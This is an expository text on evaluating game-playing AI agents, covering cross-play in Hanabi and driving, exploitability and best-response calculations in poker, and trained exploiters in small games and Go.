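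General-purpose language models may behave differently with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) placed one Grok 3 Mini model in Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini models. In teams of identical models, the two averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points. The mixed teams scored between those averages, but the evidence is preliminary and covers only this pair of models.

### Driving agents that passed the test

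In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found almost no cross-play gap. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another by self-play in a simulator built from the new city's map. For the move from Boston to Singapore, the adaptation raised the share of trips in which a car reached its goal from 42 per cent to over 90.

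They repeated the self-play stage with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings, including each seed with itself. They did this for 48 saved versions of the policy across three pairs of cities. The average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point.

This is good evidence that the driving policies do not depend on habits specific to one run. But all five seeds started from the same imitation policy, and training penalised them for moving away from it. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to this shared starting point. The equivalent in the lever game would be showing every agent the same lever before training. The result therefore supports the combination of imitation and self-play, but does not show what self-play alone would have produced.

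Wang and colleagues also tested the policies among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. The success rate fell but stayed well above that of the policy before self-play. They attribute the drop to conventions that the recorded drivers did not share, such as expecting other cars to give way. But recorded cars cannot react, so some of the failures may have happened with any policy that relies on other drivers responding normally.

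### Why the average is useless in a zero-sum game

The comparison between diagonal and off-diagonal scores works because a pair of cooperating agents can do badly together. Two opponents in a zero-sum game cannot. Suppose that $w_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s win rate against agent $j$, with draws counted as half a win and each agent playing half of its games from each side. Then

$$w_{ij} + w_{ji} = 1,$$

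so the average over all pairings is exactly 50 per cent, the same as in self-play, and the gap is zero for any set of agents. The combined score that Lanctot and colleagues used in laser tag would be zero in every cell.

Some runs train a separate policy for each side, as Territory Paint Wars did with pink and green. Pink's average might then be lower against greens from other runs than against the green from its own run, but the greens' average would be higher by the same amount.

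The useful information is in the individual cells. For example, three agents could each win 70 per cent of their games against the next one in a circle.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 30% |

All three agents win 50 per cent of their matches on average, just as three identical agents would. Yet each has an opponent that beats it 70 per cent of the time, so each has an exploitability of at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A rating system that gives each agent one number would rate all three equally and predict a 50 per cent win rate in every match, which would be wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

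An agent's worst result alone does not show whether there is a cycle. Suppose instead that A beats B and B beats C, each in 70 per cent of games, and that A beats C in 84.5 per cent, as a standard rating formula would predict. B still averages 50 per cent, with a worst result of 30 per cent. But A now beats both of the others, so one could sensibly keep A and discard them. In the cycle, whichever agent one keeps, one of the others beats it. Choosing among A, B and C at random before each game would break even against all three, although an outside agent might still beat the mixture.

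(Some bad results will appear by chance. If ten equally strong agents play 100 games per pairing, each agent's worst result will be about 43 per cent on average. A suspected cycle, like a winning exploiter, needs a fresh set of games.)

### Seeds that share a blind spot

Agents from separate runs still share a training method, and usually a network design and reward. If that method leads every run to the same mistake, cross-play will not reveal it.

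*Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a game in which this is almost certain to happen. Two teams of $N$ players compete, and each player chooses 0 or 1. The team with more 1s normally wins by the difference, but a team of all 0s beats any team that contains a 1, and it beats a team of all 1s by a fixed amount $C$.

Suppose two teams of 100 players both play all 1s, with $C = 5$. If one player on a team switches to 0, that team loses by 1 point, and if 99 switch, it loses by 99. It wins, by 5, only if all 100 switch. Players who learn individually therefore have an incentive to stay with 1. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of self-play methods, the chance that a random start leads to the all-0 solution shrinks exponentially as the teams grow.

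Ten runs that end in all 1s would tie in all 45 pairings, so the matrix would contain no cycles or bad results, even though a team of all 0s would beat all ten.

That example is artificial, but Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in a human trial of Hanabi. They asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with the best published self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other seeds, only about a point below the 22.07 average for the Other-Play agent's group. But with humans it averaged 9.15 points, against 15.75 for the Other-Play agent. The sample was small and the players were not experts, but on the 20 decks that both agents played, Other-Play did better on 15 and worse on three. The self-play agent's good score with similarly trained agents was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with people.

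Varying the training code does not necessarily make cross-play a harder test. Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai by changing details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of hidden layers, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 versions that performed poorly in self-play. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the error. They take this as support for the usual practice of varying only the seed. However, they tested only one game, and all the versions used Other-Play, which was the shared feature most likely to make the agents agree.

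Partners produced by a different method make a harder test. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) reports that a Hanabi agent called Rainbow scored 22.01 with a copy of itself and less than one point with either of two rule-based programs. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) puts ten agents from each of two training methods into a single 20 by 20 matrix, so each agent plays with partners from both methods. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supplies Hanabi partners built from more than 100,000 human games. Researchers must register their experiments before getting access to these partners, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

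In competitive games, adding a wider choice of agents to an ordinary cross-play matrix still leaves out the most important opponent, an agent trained to beat the policy under test.

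## Poker: computing and bounding worst-case losses

Researchers can compute the most damaging opponent exactly in heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards then appear in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one, and the better hand wins the pot unless someone has folded. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet. No-limit hold'em allows any bet up to all of a player's chips, which makes the game far too large for an exact calculation, so researchers compute lower bounds on the worst-case loss instead.

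### The cost of folding every hand

Before each game, one player must put a set amount called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in the small blind, which is half as much. They swap roles after every game. Researchers express results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), so that the stakes don't matter. A player who always folds at once loses 1,000 of these units as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, for an average of

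$$\frac{1000 + 500}{2} = 750 \text{ mbb/g}.$$

A policy with an exploitability above 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand would lose less to its worst-case opponent by folding every hand. For comparison, a professional player aims to win at least 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Why match results were not enough

Luck is one problem with poker matches. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) warn that even 80,000 games may not be enough to tell apart two players of considerably different skill. Computer programs can play more games than that. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) also removed some of the luck by replaying the same cards with the seats swapped.

 

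A match also involves only one opponent, and playing more games does not solve this problem. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and compared it with each program's results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
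|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO was even more exploitable, but it won the competition event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its strategy uses no randomness and risks larger worst-case losses to win more from weak opponents.

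These figures are for an opponent who knows the program's complete strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone without that knowledge could win even 135 from the best program in the table.

### An exact best response in a day

The opponent in poker can't see the tested program's private cards, so a best response relies on how likely each hand is, given how the program has bet. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each final position, it averages the opponent's winnings over the hands the program might hold. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, it keeps the action with the highest average. The value at the start of the game is the best response's average winnings from one seat, and exploitability is the mean over both seats.

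Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, so visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues found several ways to avoid most of this work. The program's betting cannot depend on the opponent's private cards, so its hand probabilities are the same for all of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands. Computing them once for each public situation made the calculation about 110 times faster, by their estimate. Sorting hands by strength made the final comparisons 7.7 times faster, and merging situations that differ only in the names of the suits shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take one processor 76 days or 72 processors just over a day.

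### Improving in the simplified game, getting worse in the real one

Many of the competing programs used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. CFR repeatedly plays a strategy against itself and adds up each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did. Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* that CFR then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, and that the average of its strategies converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

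Full limit hold'em was too large for this at the time, so teams solved a simplified version. They grouped hands of similar strength into buckets, and the strategy had to play every hand in a bucket the same way. Its self-play opponent had the same restriction.

Johanson and colleagues tracked exploitability in the full game while CFR ran on two simplified games. Full-game exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily, even though exploitability in the simplified games was still falling. They call this a form of overfitting, which measurements in the simplified games alone would not have revealed.

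Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, put numbers on the effect and tested a remedy.

| Simplified game | Lowest exploitability under CFR | Final exploitability under CFR | After training against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets | 241 | 289 | 61 |

(All figures are exploitability in the full game, in mbb/g. The two simplified games are almost equal in size, because a strategy in the 10-bucket game also remembers its buckets from earlier rounds.)

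Both runs reached their lowest point within an hour. Further training then made the strategies 10 and 20 per cent more exploitable.

An experiment on a two-round version of hold'em shows that the training opponent affects exploitability at least as much as the buckets do, although a strategy that cannot tell two hands apart is bound to make mistakes. CFR reached an exploitability of 103 when both players used buckets, and 25 when only the learner used them and its opponent could distinguish every hand. The learner's buckets were the same in both cases, so they could represent a much safer strategy than ordinary self-play found. A bucketed opponent cannot exploit mistakes that depend on differences within a bucket, so training against it gives the learner no incentive to correct them.

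In full hold'em, an opponent that distinguishes every hand and learns by CFR would need 140 terabytes of memory. CFR-BR replaces this opponent with one that plays a best response to the learner's current strategy. Computing a complete best response on every iteration would take far too long, so the algorithm samples some of the public cards and computes the best response only for the part of the game that follows them. In the simplified game used for Hyperborean's 2011 entry, which was about a hundred times larger than those in the table, CFR-BR cut exploitability from 104 to 41.

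Once training in Territory Paint Wars included the random player, results against it no longer measured performance against a new opponent. CFR-BR avoids this problem because exact exploitability already accounts for every possible opponent.

The safer strategies still lost to the CFR strategies from the same simplified games, by 17 to 26 mbb/g. The CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game, so no other strategy in that game can gain much against it, and one that guards against a stronger opponent does somewhat worse. A team that chose between them by playing a match would have kept the strategy that was more than three times as exploitable.

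Johanson and colleagues found that exploitability fell consistently as the simplified game distinguished between more hands, although earlier work on toy poker had found exceptions. Surprisingly, a strategy trained as if every win paid 7 per cent extra was less exploitable in the real game than one trained on the true payoffs, at 227 against 235. The researchers suggest that the inflated payoffs may mask some of the errors that the simplification introduces.

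### Local best response, step by step

No-limit hold'em has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many for even the accelerated calculation. Lisý and Bowling therefore built local best response (LBR), an opponent that looks only one action ahead. LBR needs access to the tested program's strategy, including the probability of each action with each possible hand.

LBR starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that on the last round the program is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which beats LBR's, or a weak one, which loses to it. If the program checks (declines to bet) with a quarter of its strong hands and three quarters of its weak ones, a check lowers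 the probability of a strong hand from 50 to 25 per cent.

LBR then values each of its options on the assumption that both players will only check or call for the rest of the game. If the pot is $P$, matching the current bet costs $c$, and LBR's chance of winning is $w$, then calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

In the example, let the pot be 10 big blinds. There is no bet to match, so $c = 0$ and checking is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 big blinds.

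A bet may also make the program fold. If it folds with probability $f$, and LBR wins with probability $w'$ against the hands that do not fold, a bet of $a$ is worth

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the program would fold half of its weak hands to a bet of 10 and none of its strong ones. Then $f$ is 0.375 and $w'$ is 0.6, so the bet is worth 3.75 + 0.625 × (12 − 4) = 8.75. LBR bets because 8.75 is more than 7.5. Folding has a value of zero, so LBR folds only if every other option has a negative value.

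LBR plays complete games under the normal rules and never sees the program's cards. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, as any opponent's would be.

### Competition programs that should have folded

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. In rounds where LBR had no choice of action under a given setting, it checked or called.

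| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also a pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

(Figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/g.)

Every program lost more than three big blinds per game in at least one setting, over four times what a player loses by always folding. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds per game (24 mbb/g) of each other in their matches. An opponent whose only bets were pot-sized or all-in could inflict most of the losses, and the programs had almost always allowed for those bets in training. Lisý and Bowling therefore attribute most of the losses to the way the programs grouped hands.

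The table also shows that the bound depends heavily on LBR's settings. With 56 bet sizes against Hyperborean, LBR won 4,675 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet, but only 574 when it could bet from the start. Extra options could not hurt a perfect opponent, which could ignore them, but they can hurt LBR because it takes whatever looks best at the moment. A large early bet may make the program fold while the pot is small, when it would have lost more through a mistake later in the hand.

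This is easy to check against a program that always calls. The best response is to wait for all the public cards, then go all-in with any hand that has a better than even chance of winning. Half of all hands qualify, and they win three quarters of the time on average. With 200 big blinds at stake, the gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per game. LBR won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. It won 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead and sometimes fell behind when more cards appeared. It won nothing when it could only fold or call.

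LBR can win less when given more bet sizes, even if the timing stays the same. Against Slumbot, it won 4,020 with two bet sizes and 3,763 with 56, so it makes sense to try several settings and report the largest gain, as Moravčík and colleagues do.

Comparisons between programs need more care because the measured gains are only lower bounds on exploitability, and a better exploiter could change the gap between two programs or reverse their order. Moravčík and colleagues describe Act1 as about 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable than Slumbot by this measure, though the two were level in matches. But the largest gains in the table against these two programs, 4,020 and 3,302 mbb/g, are only about 700 apart.

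### What LBR's losses to DeepStack can show

At each decision, DeepStack runs CFR on the part of the game immediately ahead, starting from the actual cards and bets, instead of following a stored strategy for a simplified game. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth beyond that part. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved, at least approximately.

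LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings tested, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. It lost least with two bet sizes and most with 56, though the margins of error overlap. The paper's main table lists the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability as 0, with a note that LBR found no positive bound. Exploitability cannot be negative, so a lower bound of 0 would hold without any testing.

A loss by LBR can be weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, as another program in the same tests shows. Full Cards distinguishes every hand, but its training allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. When LBR used the same bets, it lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response with those bets won 90 mbb/g. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g, more than three times what Full Cards would have lost by folding every hand. LBR won so much because Full Cards had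 to treat each unfamiliar bet as one it had trained on.

DeepStack has no need to round unfamiliar bets in this way, so it should not share that weakness. There is also a theorem behind it. If the network's errors are smaller than $\epsilon$ and each calculation runs for $T$ iterations, exploitability is below

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. They do not claim that the LBR results prove DeepStack flawless, only that its flaws would take a more sophisticated search to find. That is a fair reading, and the results do show that it lacks the weaknesses that LBR found so easily in the competition programs.

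DeepStack also played 44,852 games against 33 professionals, none of whom had taken part in its training, and won by an average of 492 mbb/g. Correcting statistically for luck changed this to 486 mbb/g and greatly reduced the uncertainty. For any panel of opponents, the best opponent's result is more informative about exploitability than the average. Among the 11 players who completed all 3,000 of their games, the most successful lost an estimated 70 mbb/g, with a margin of error of 119, so this player may have broken even or won slightly. The professionals also had only four weeks to play and, unlike LBR, could not inspect DeepStack's strategy.

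### Training an opponent instead

*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents tools for testing no-limit poker programs and proposes a learned best response alongside LBR. Like the exploiters that Timbers and colleagues trained for chess, a reinforcement-learning agent practises against the frozen program. After training, the two play a separate match, and the agent's winnings are the estimate of exploitability.

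Such an agent can learn plans that run over several rounds, such as keeping a pot small until the program is likely to make a large mistake. LBR cannot, because it assumes that all betting will stop after its next action. LBR also needs the program's action probabilities for every hand, while the learned agent only needs to play against the program. However, each new program requires another training run, which may fail, and no-limit hold'em has no exact answer to check the result against.

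## Games small enough for exact answers: checking trained exploiters

Researchers can compare a trained exploiter's winnings with a policy's exact exploitability in small games, but not in no-limit hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, and used it to compare seven training methods over 7,000 runs. The comparison shows how exploitable policies are after different kinds of self-play. Researchers could also use the software to measure how much of a policy's exploitability a trained exploiter finds.

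### The five games

In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns claiming how many of the four dice show a particular face, raising the claim each time, until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a nine-cell board in which players cannot see each other's moves. (In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other the left and right.) A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules, but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

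| Game | Game states | Information states | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.24 billion | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

An information state is everything a player knows when choosing an action, and a policy must specify how to act in each one. Leduc poker, the usual test for these methods, has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in such a small game depends on getting a few often-repeated decisions almost exactly right. In a large game, a policy has to play well in situations that did not come up in training.

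With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, exploitability runs from 0 to 1. In 3x3 Dark Hex, the first player can always force a win and there are no draws. The exploitability of a policy that moves first is therefore the share $p$ of games it loses to its most damaging opponent, since $[1 - (1 - 2p)]/2 = p$.

The software represents each policy as a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of actions the player might take, so it doesn't have to walk through billions of states. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists and the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. Fixing $y$ and computing $Ay$ gives the value of each of player 1's sequences against that opponent. The software then works backwards, keeping the best action at each information state, to find the best response. The lists are about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree, and the software generates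 $A$ piece by piece instead of storing it. The calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. OpenSpiel's standard routine ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

### Seven methods, tuned and then retested

Three of the methods are general-purpose policy-gradient algorithms, namely PPO, its relative phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Rudolph and colleagues implemented MMD as PPO with an extra penalty on large changes. In all three, one network plays both seats against its current self.

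The other four come from game theory. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is Heinrich and Silver's method. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds on the double oracle algorithm, repeatedly solves the small game in which each player picks one of the policies trained so far, trains a best response to that solution, and adds the response to the set. ESCHER is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) changes the rewards during self-play to make the policy settle. An earlier team used it for the board game Stratego.

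Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings for each method, 350 in all, and ran each combination with three seeds in each of the five games, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best combinations for each method and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The best of 50 combinations probably scored well partly by luck, and the second round removes that advantage. The two rounds took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

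The policy-gradient methods reached the lowest exploitability, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In a separate check against earlier published results, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. PSRO was far more exploitable with most settings.

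| Game | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median | PSRO with longer training per response, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

(A 10th percentile of 0.72 means that a tenth of the settings did at least that well.)

An exploitability of 1.00 means some opponent wins every game from either seat. In the last column, each best response had 20 times as many training games, and the results got worse. This is probably because the same total budget allowed fewer rounds.

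Methods of this family are known to converge slowly even without neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran the classical algorithms with exact calculations. After 512 rounds of Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, exploitability was still 0.287 for fictitious play, compared with 0.016 for counterfactual regret minimisation and less than 0.001 for a variant that gives less weight to early rounds. The paper's appendix uses the full sum where its main text uses half, so these three figures may need halving. A neural version of fictitious play or double oracle must also learn each best response from experience.

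Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that policy gradients would do well, and they also tuned the competing methods, so the tuning deserves some suspicion. They invite this scrutiny and published every run. Their search varied each setting by a factor of up to eight around a default. For the policy gradients, the default amount of randomness came from earlier work on games of this kind, while the defaults for NFSP came mostly from an example for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. This gives policy gradients an advantage, although ESCHER still did badly with main defaults taken from Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex board.

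The study also tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation, though dozens exist. Four of its five games are similar. Early experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. The results are strong evidence that researchers had underrated PPO in these games, but weak evidence that no game-theoretic method can beat it.

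### Why matches had been a poor guide

Before these tools existed, most papers on large hidden-information games compared programs by playing them against each other, usually with PPO as the weak baseline. Non-transitivity is one reason to distrust such comparisons. A change of settings may improve results against one opponent and worsen them against another, so researchers can't tell which setting to keep. Each paper also chose its own opponents, so readers could not compare scores across papers. And researchers who expected PPO to fail had little reason to spend weeks tuning it.

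In the benchmark's own matches, though, the methods ranked much as they did under exploitability. The three policy-gradient methods finished within 0.03 points per game of each other in all five games. They beat NFSP by 0.08 to 0.30 and PSRO by 0.27 to 0.49. Cycles between methods therefore can't explain much here, at least among well-tuned versions.

Poor tuning is the more likely explanation. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with an entropy coefficient (the setting that rewards randomness) between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Forkel and colleagues found something similar in Hanabi, where raising the same coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 almost closed the cross-play gap. A researcher who ran a library's PPO with its default settings would have seen it fail, and could easily have blamed self-play.

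### How far this defends plain self-play

The successful runs kept no library of past opponents and averaged no old policies, so the training opponent was simply the current policy. In that sense the results do defend plain self-play. But each update did more than chase reward. MMD's rule, in its exact form, makes this explicit:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

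Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, such as an even mix of all actions, and the third keeps it close to the previous policy. PPO and phasic policy gradient have rough equivalents of all three terms.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term matters. Suppose that a policy close to the even mix plays its own copy and updates by this rule. Each update then multiplies its distance from the even mix by about

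$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.3$ and no pull towards the reference ($\alpha = 0$), the factor is 1.015, so the policy spirals outwards and its distance from equilibrium grows by 1.5 per cent at each step. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowers the factor to 0.985, and the policy spirals in towards equilibrium.

The even mix is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games, so pulling the policy too strongly toward it makes the policy play bad moves too often, while pulling too weakly lets the policy cycle. Rudolph and colleagues found a value in between by ranking the settings on exact exploitability. Nobody can compute exact exploitability in StarCraft or full-scale poker, and the self-play score can't replace it because every setting scores zero in a symmetric game.

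Tuning did not entirely remove the problem. An exploitability of 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex means that the worst-case opponent wins about 60 per cent of its games, if none are drawn.

### Training an exploiter by search

When exact calculation is impossible, researchers can train an exploiter against the frozen policy. Apart from sampling error, the exploiter's average winnings in new games, played from both seats after training, are a lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, 10,000 games are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.02.

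Timbers and colleagues built their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, on the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. The initials stand for "information set Monte Carlo tree search" and "best response". At each of its turns, the exploiter takes these steps:

1. It computes how likely each hidden state is, such as each hand the opponent could hold, from the probability that the frozen policy would have acted as it did. Local best response makes the same calculation in poker.
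2. It draws one hidden state at random according to those probabilities.
3. It simulates the game from there. The frozen policy chooses the opponent's moves. For its own moves, the exploiter picks the action with the best sum of average result so far and an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions that its neural network favours and that it has tried less often.
4. On reaching a position outside its search tree, it adds the position and takes the network's estimate of the final result. If the simulated game ends first, it takes the real result. It then updates the averages for the actions along the way.
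5. After a set number of simulations, it chooses an action according to how often it tried each one.

The exploiter's finished games then train the network. If $z$ is the result of a game, $v$ the network's prediction of it, $p$ the network's action probabilities and $\hat{p}$ the proportions in which the search tried the actions, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \hat{p}^{\top}\log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

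The first term makes predictions more accurate, and the second teaches the network to favour the moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A better network improves the next search, which supplies better training examples.

Local best response assumes that all betting stops after its next action. The network replaces this assumption with value estimates, which also work in games other than poker.

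The first step needs access to the frozen policy's probabilities. If a program outputs only its chosen actions, one can estimate them by querying it many times or by training a second network to imitate it. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter's search, but the final games are still played against the real program, so the winnings are still a valid lower bound on the program's exploitability.

### Checking the exploiter against exact values

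Timbers and colleagues first used opponents whose exploitability they could compute or look up. The table gives results for three very simple players in limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind. The figures are NashConv, which is why the player who always folds is listed at 1,500 instead of 750.

| Frozen policy | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
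| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Against the random player, ISMCTS-BR found 90 per cent of the available winnings and local best response found 65 per cent. Local best response did slightly better against the player who always calls, because its assumption about future betting is exactly right for that opponent.

These players ignore their cards, so Timbers and colleagues also tested policies from ten rounds of CFR+, which respond to the situation but still make mistakes. In seven small games, including the bidding game Goofspiel and reduced versions of the chase game Scotland Yard, the exploiter found between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the exact NashConv. It also came close to the exact value against policies from more rounds of CFR+, but percentages are less useful there because exploitability is near zero, so even a tiny absolute error is a large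 percentage of it.

Success in small games did not carry over to no-limit hold'em. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the 2016 competition program, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had won less from the original program, 522 and 763, in the two settings where it could act freely from the start. But Lisý and Bowling had won 4,020 from Slumbot by making local best response check or call until the third round. ISMCTS-BR could in principle have learned the same waiting strategy, since nothing restricted its actions. Unless the reconstruction was much harder to exploit than the original, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third of what local best response had already shown was possible.

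Calibrating on solvable games can expose a broken exploiter, and Timbers and colleagues say it helped them develop theirs. But it can't show how well the exploiter performs in a game many orders of magnitude larger, so the 95 per cent from small games shouldn't be used as a correction factor to conclude that Slumbot's true exploitability is about 1,325.

### Three results in Go

The Go experiments show how much an estimate can change depending on how the exploiter is trained. Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style agents, one that learned to evaluate positions from final results and one that learned from estimates 25 steps ahead. The first won only 23.25 per cent of its games against the second. But the exploiter won about 20 per cent of games against the first and about 40 per cent against the second, so Timbers and colleagues describe the weaker player as less exploitable.

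That conclusion is less certain than it looks. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an exploiter that wins 40 per cent of its games has a gain of −0.1 over an even score of 0.5. Its gain against the other agent is −0.3. Neither result shows that exploitability is above zero. They show only that this exploiter did better against one agent than the other, and a stronger exploiter might reverse the order.

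The exploiter did better when its training opponent was made stronger in stages. AlphaZero normally simulates 800 continuations before each move. Timbers and colleagues first trained the exploiter against an agent that used a single simulation, then increased the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. With this curriculum, the exploiter's results rose to around 90 per cent. They do not say which stage that figure comes from, so it may not be the win rate against the full 800-simulation agent. An exploiter that wins 90 per cent of its games has a gain of 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, which proves that the agent has a serious weakness.

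The curriculum probably helps because an exploiter learns little when it hardly ever wins, and an opponent with little search makes mistakes that even a beginner can exploit. Some of those mistakes may remain, in a subtler form, when the opponent searches more.

### Two errors in opposite directions

A poorly trained exploiter makes a policy look safer than it is. The exploiter may be weak because of a short training run, a small network, too little exploration or, as in Go, too strong an opponent at the start. More test games do not help, because they only measure the same weak exploiter more precisely.

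Reporting the highest measured gain among many exploiters can make a policy look more exploitable than it is. Suppose ten exploiters each have a true gain of zero against the frozen policy, and each plays 100 games worth +1 or −1. The standard error of each measured gain is 0.1, and the highest of the ten will average about 0.15 by luck alone. With fifty exploiters, it will average about 0.22. The same thing happens with one exploiter if a researcher tests it throughout training and reports its best result. The inflated figure can exceed the true exploitability, so it is no longer a lower bound.

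These two errors do not reliably cancel. Training more exploiters to reduce the first makes the second worse, unless the final score comes from new games.

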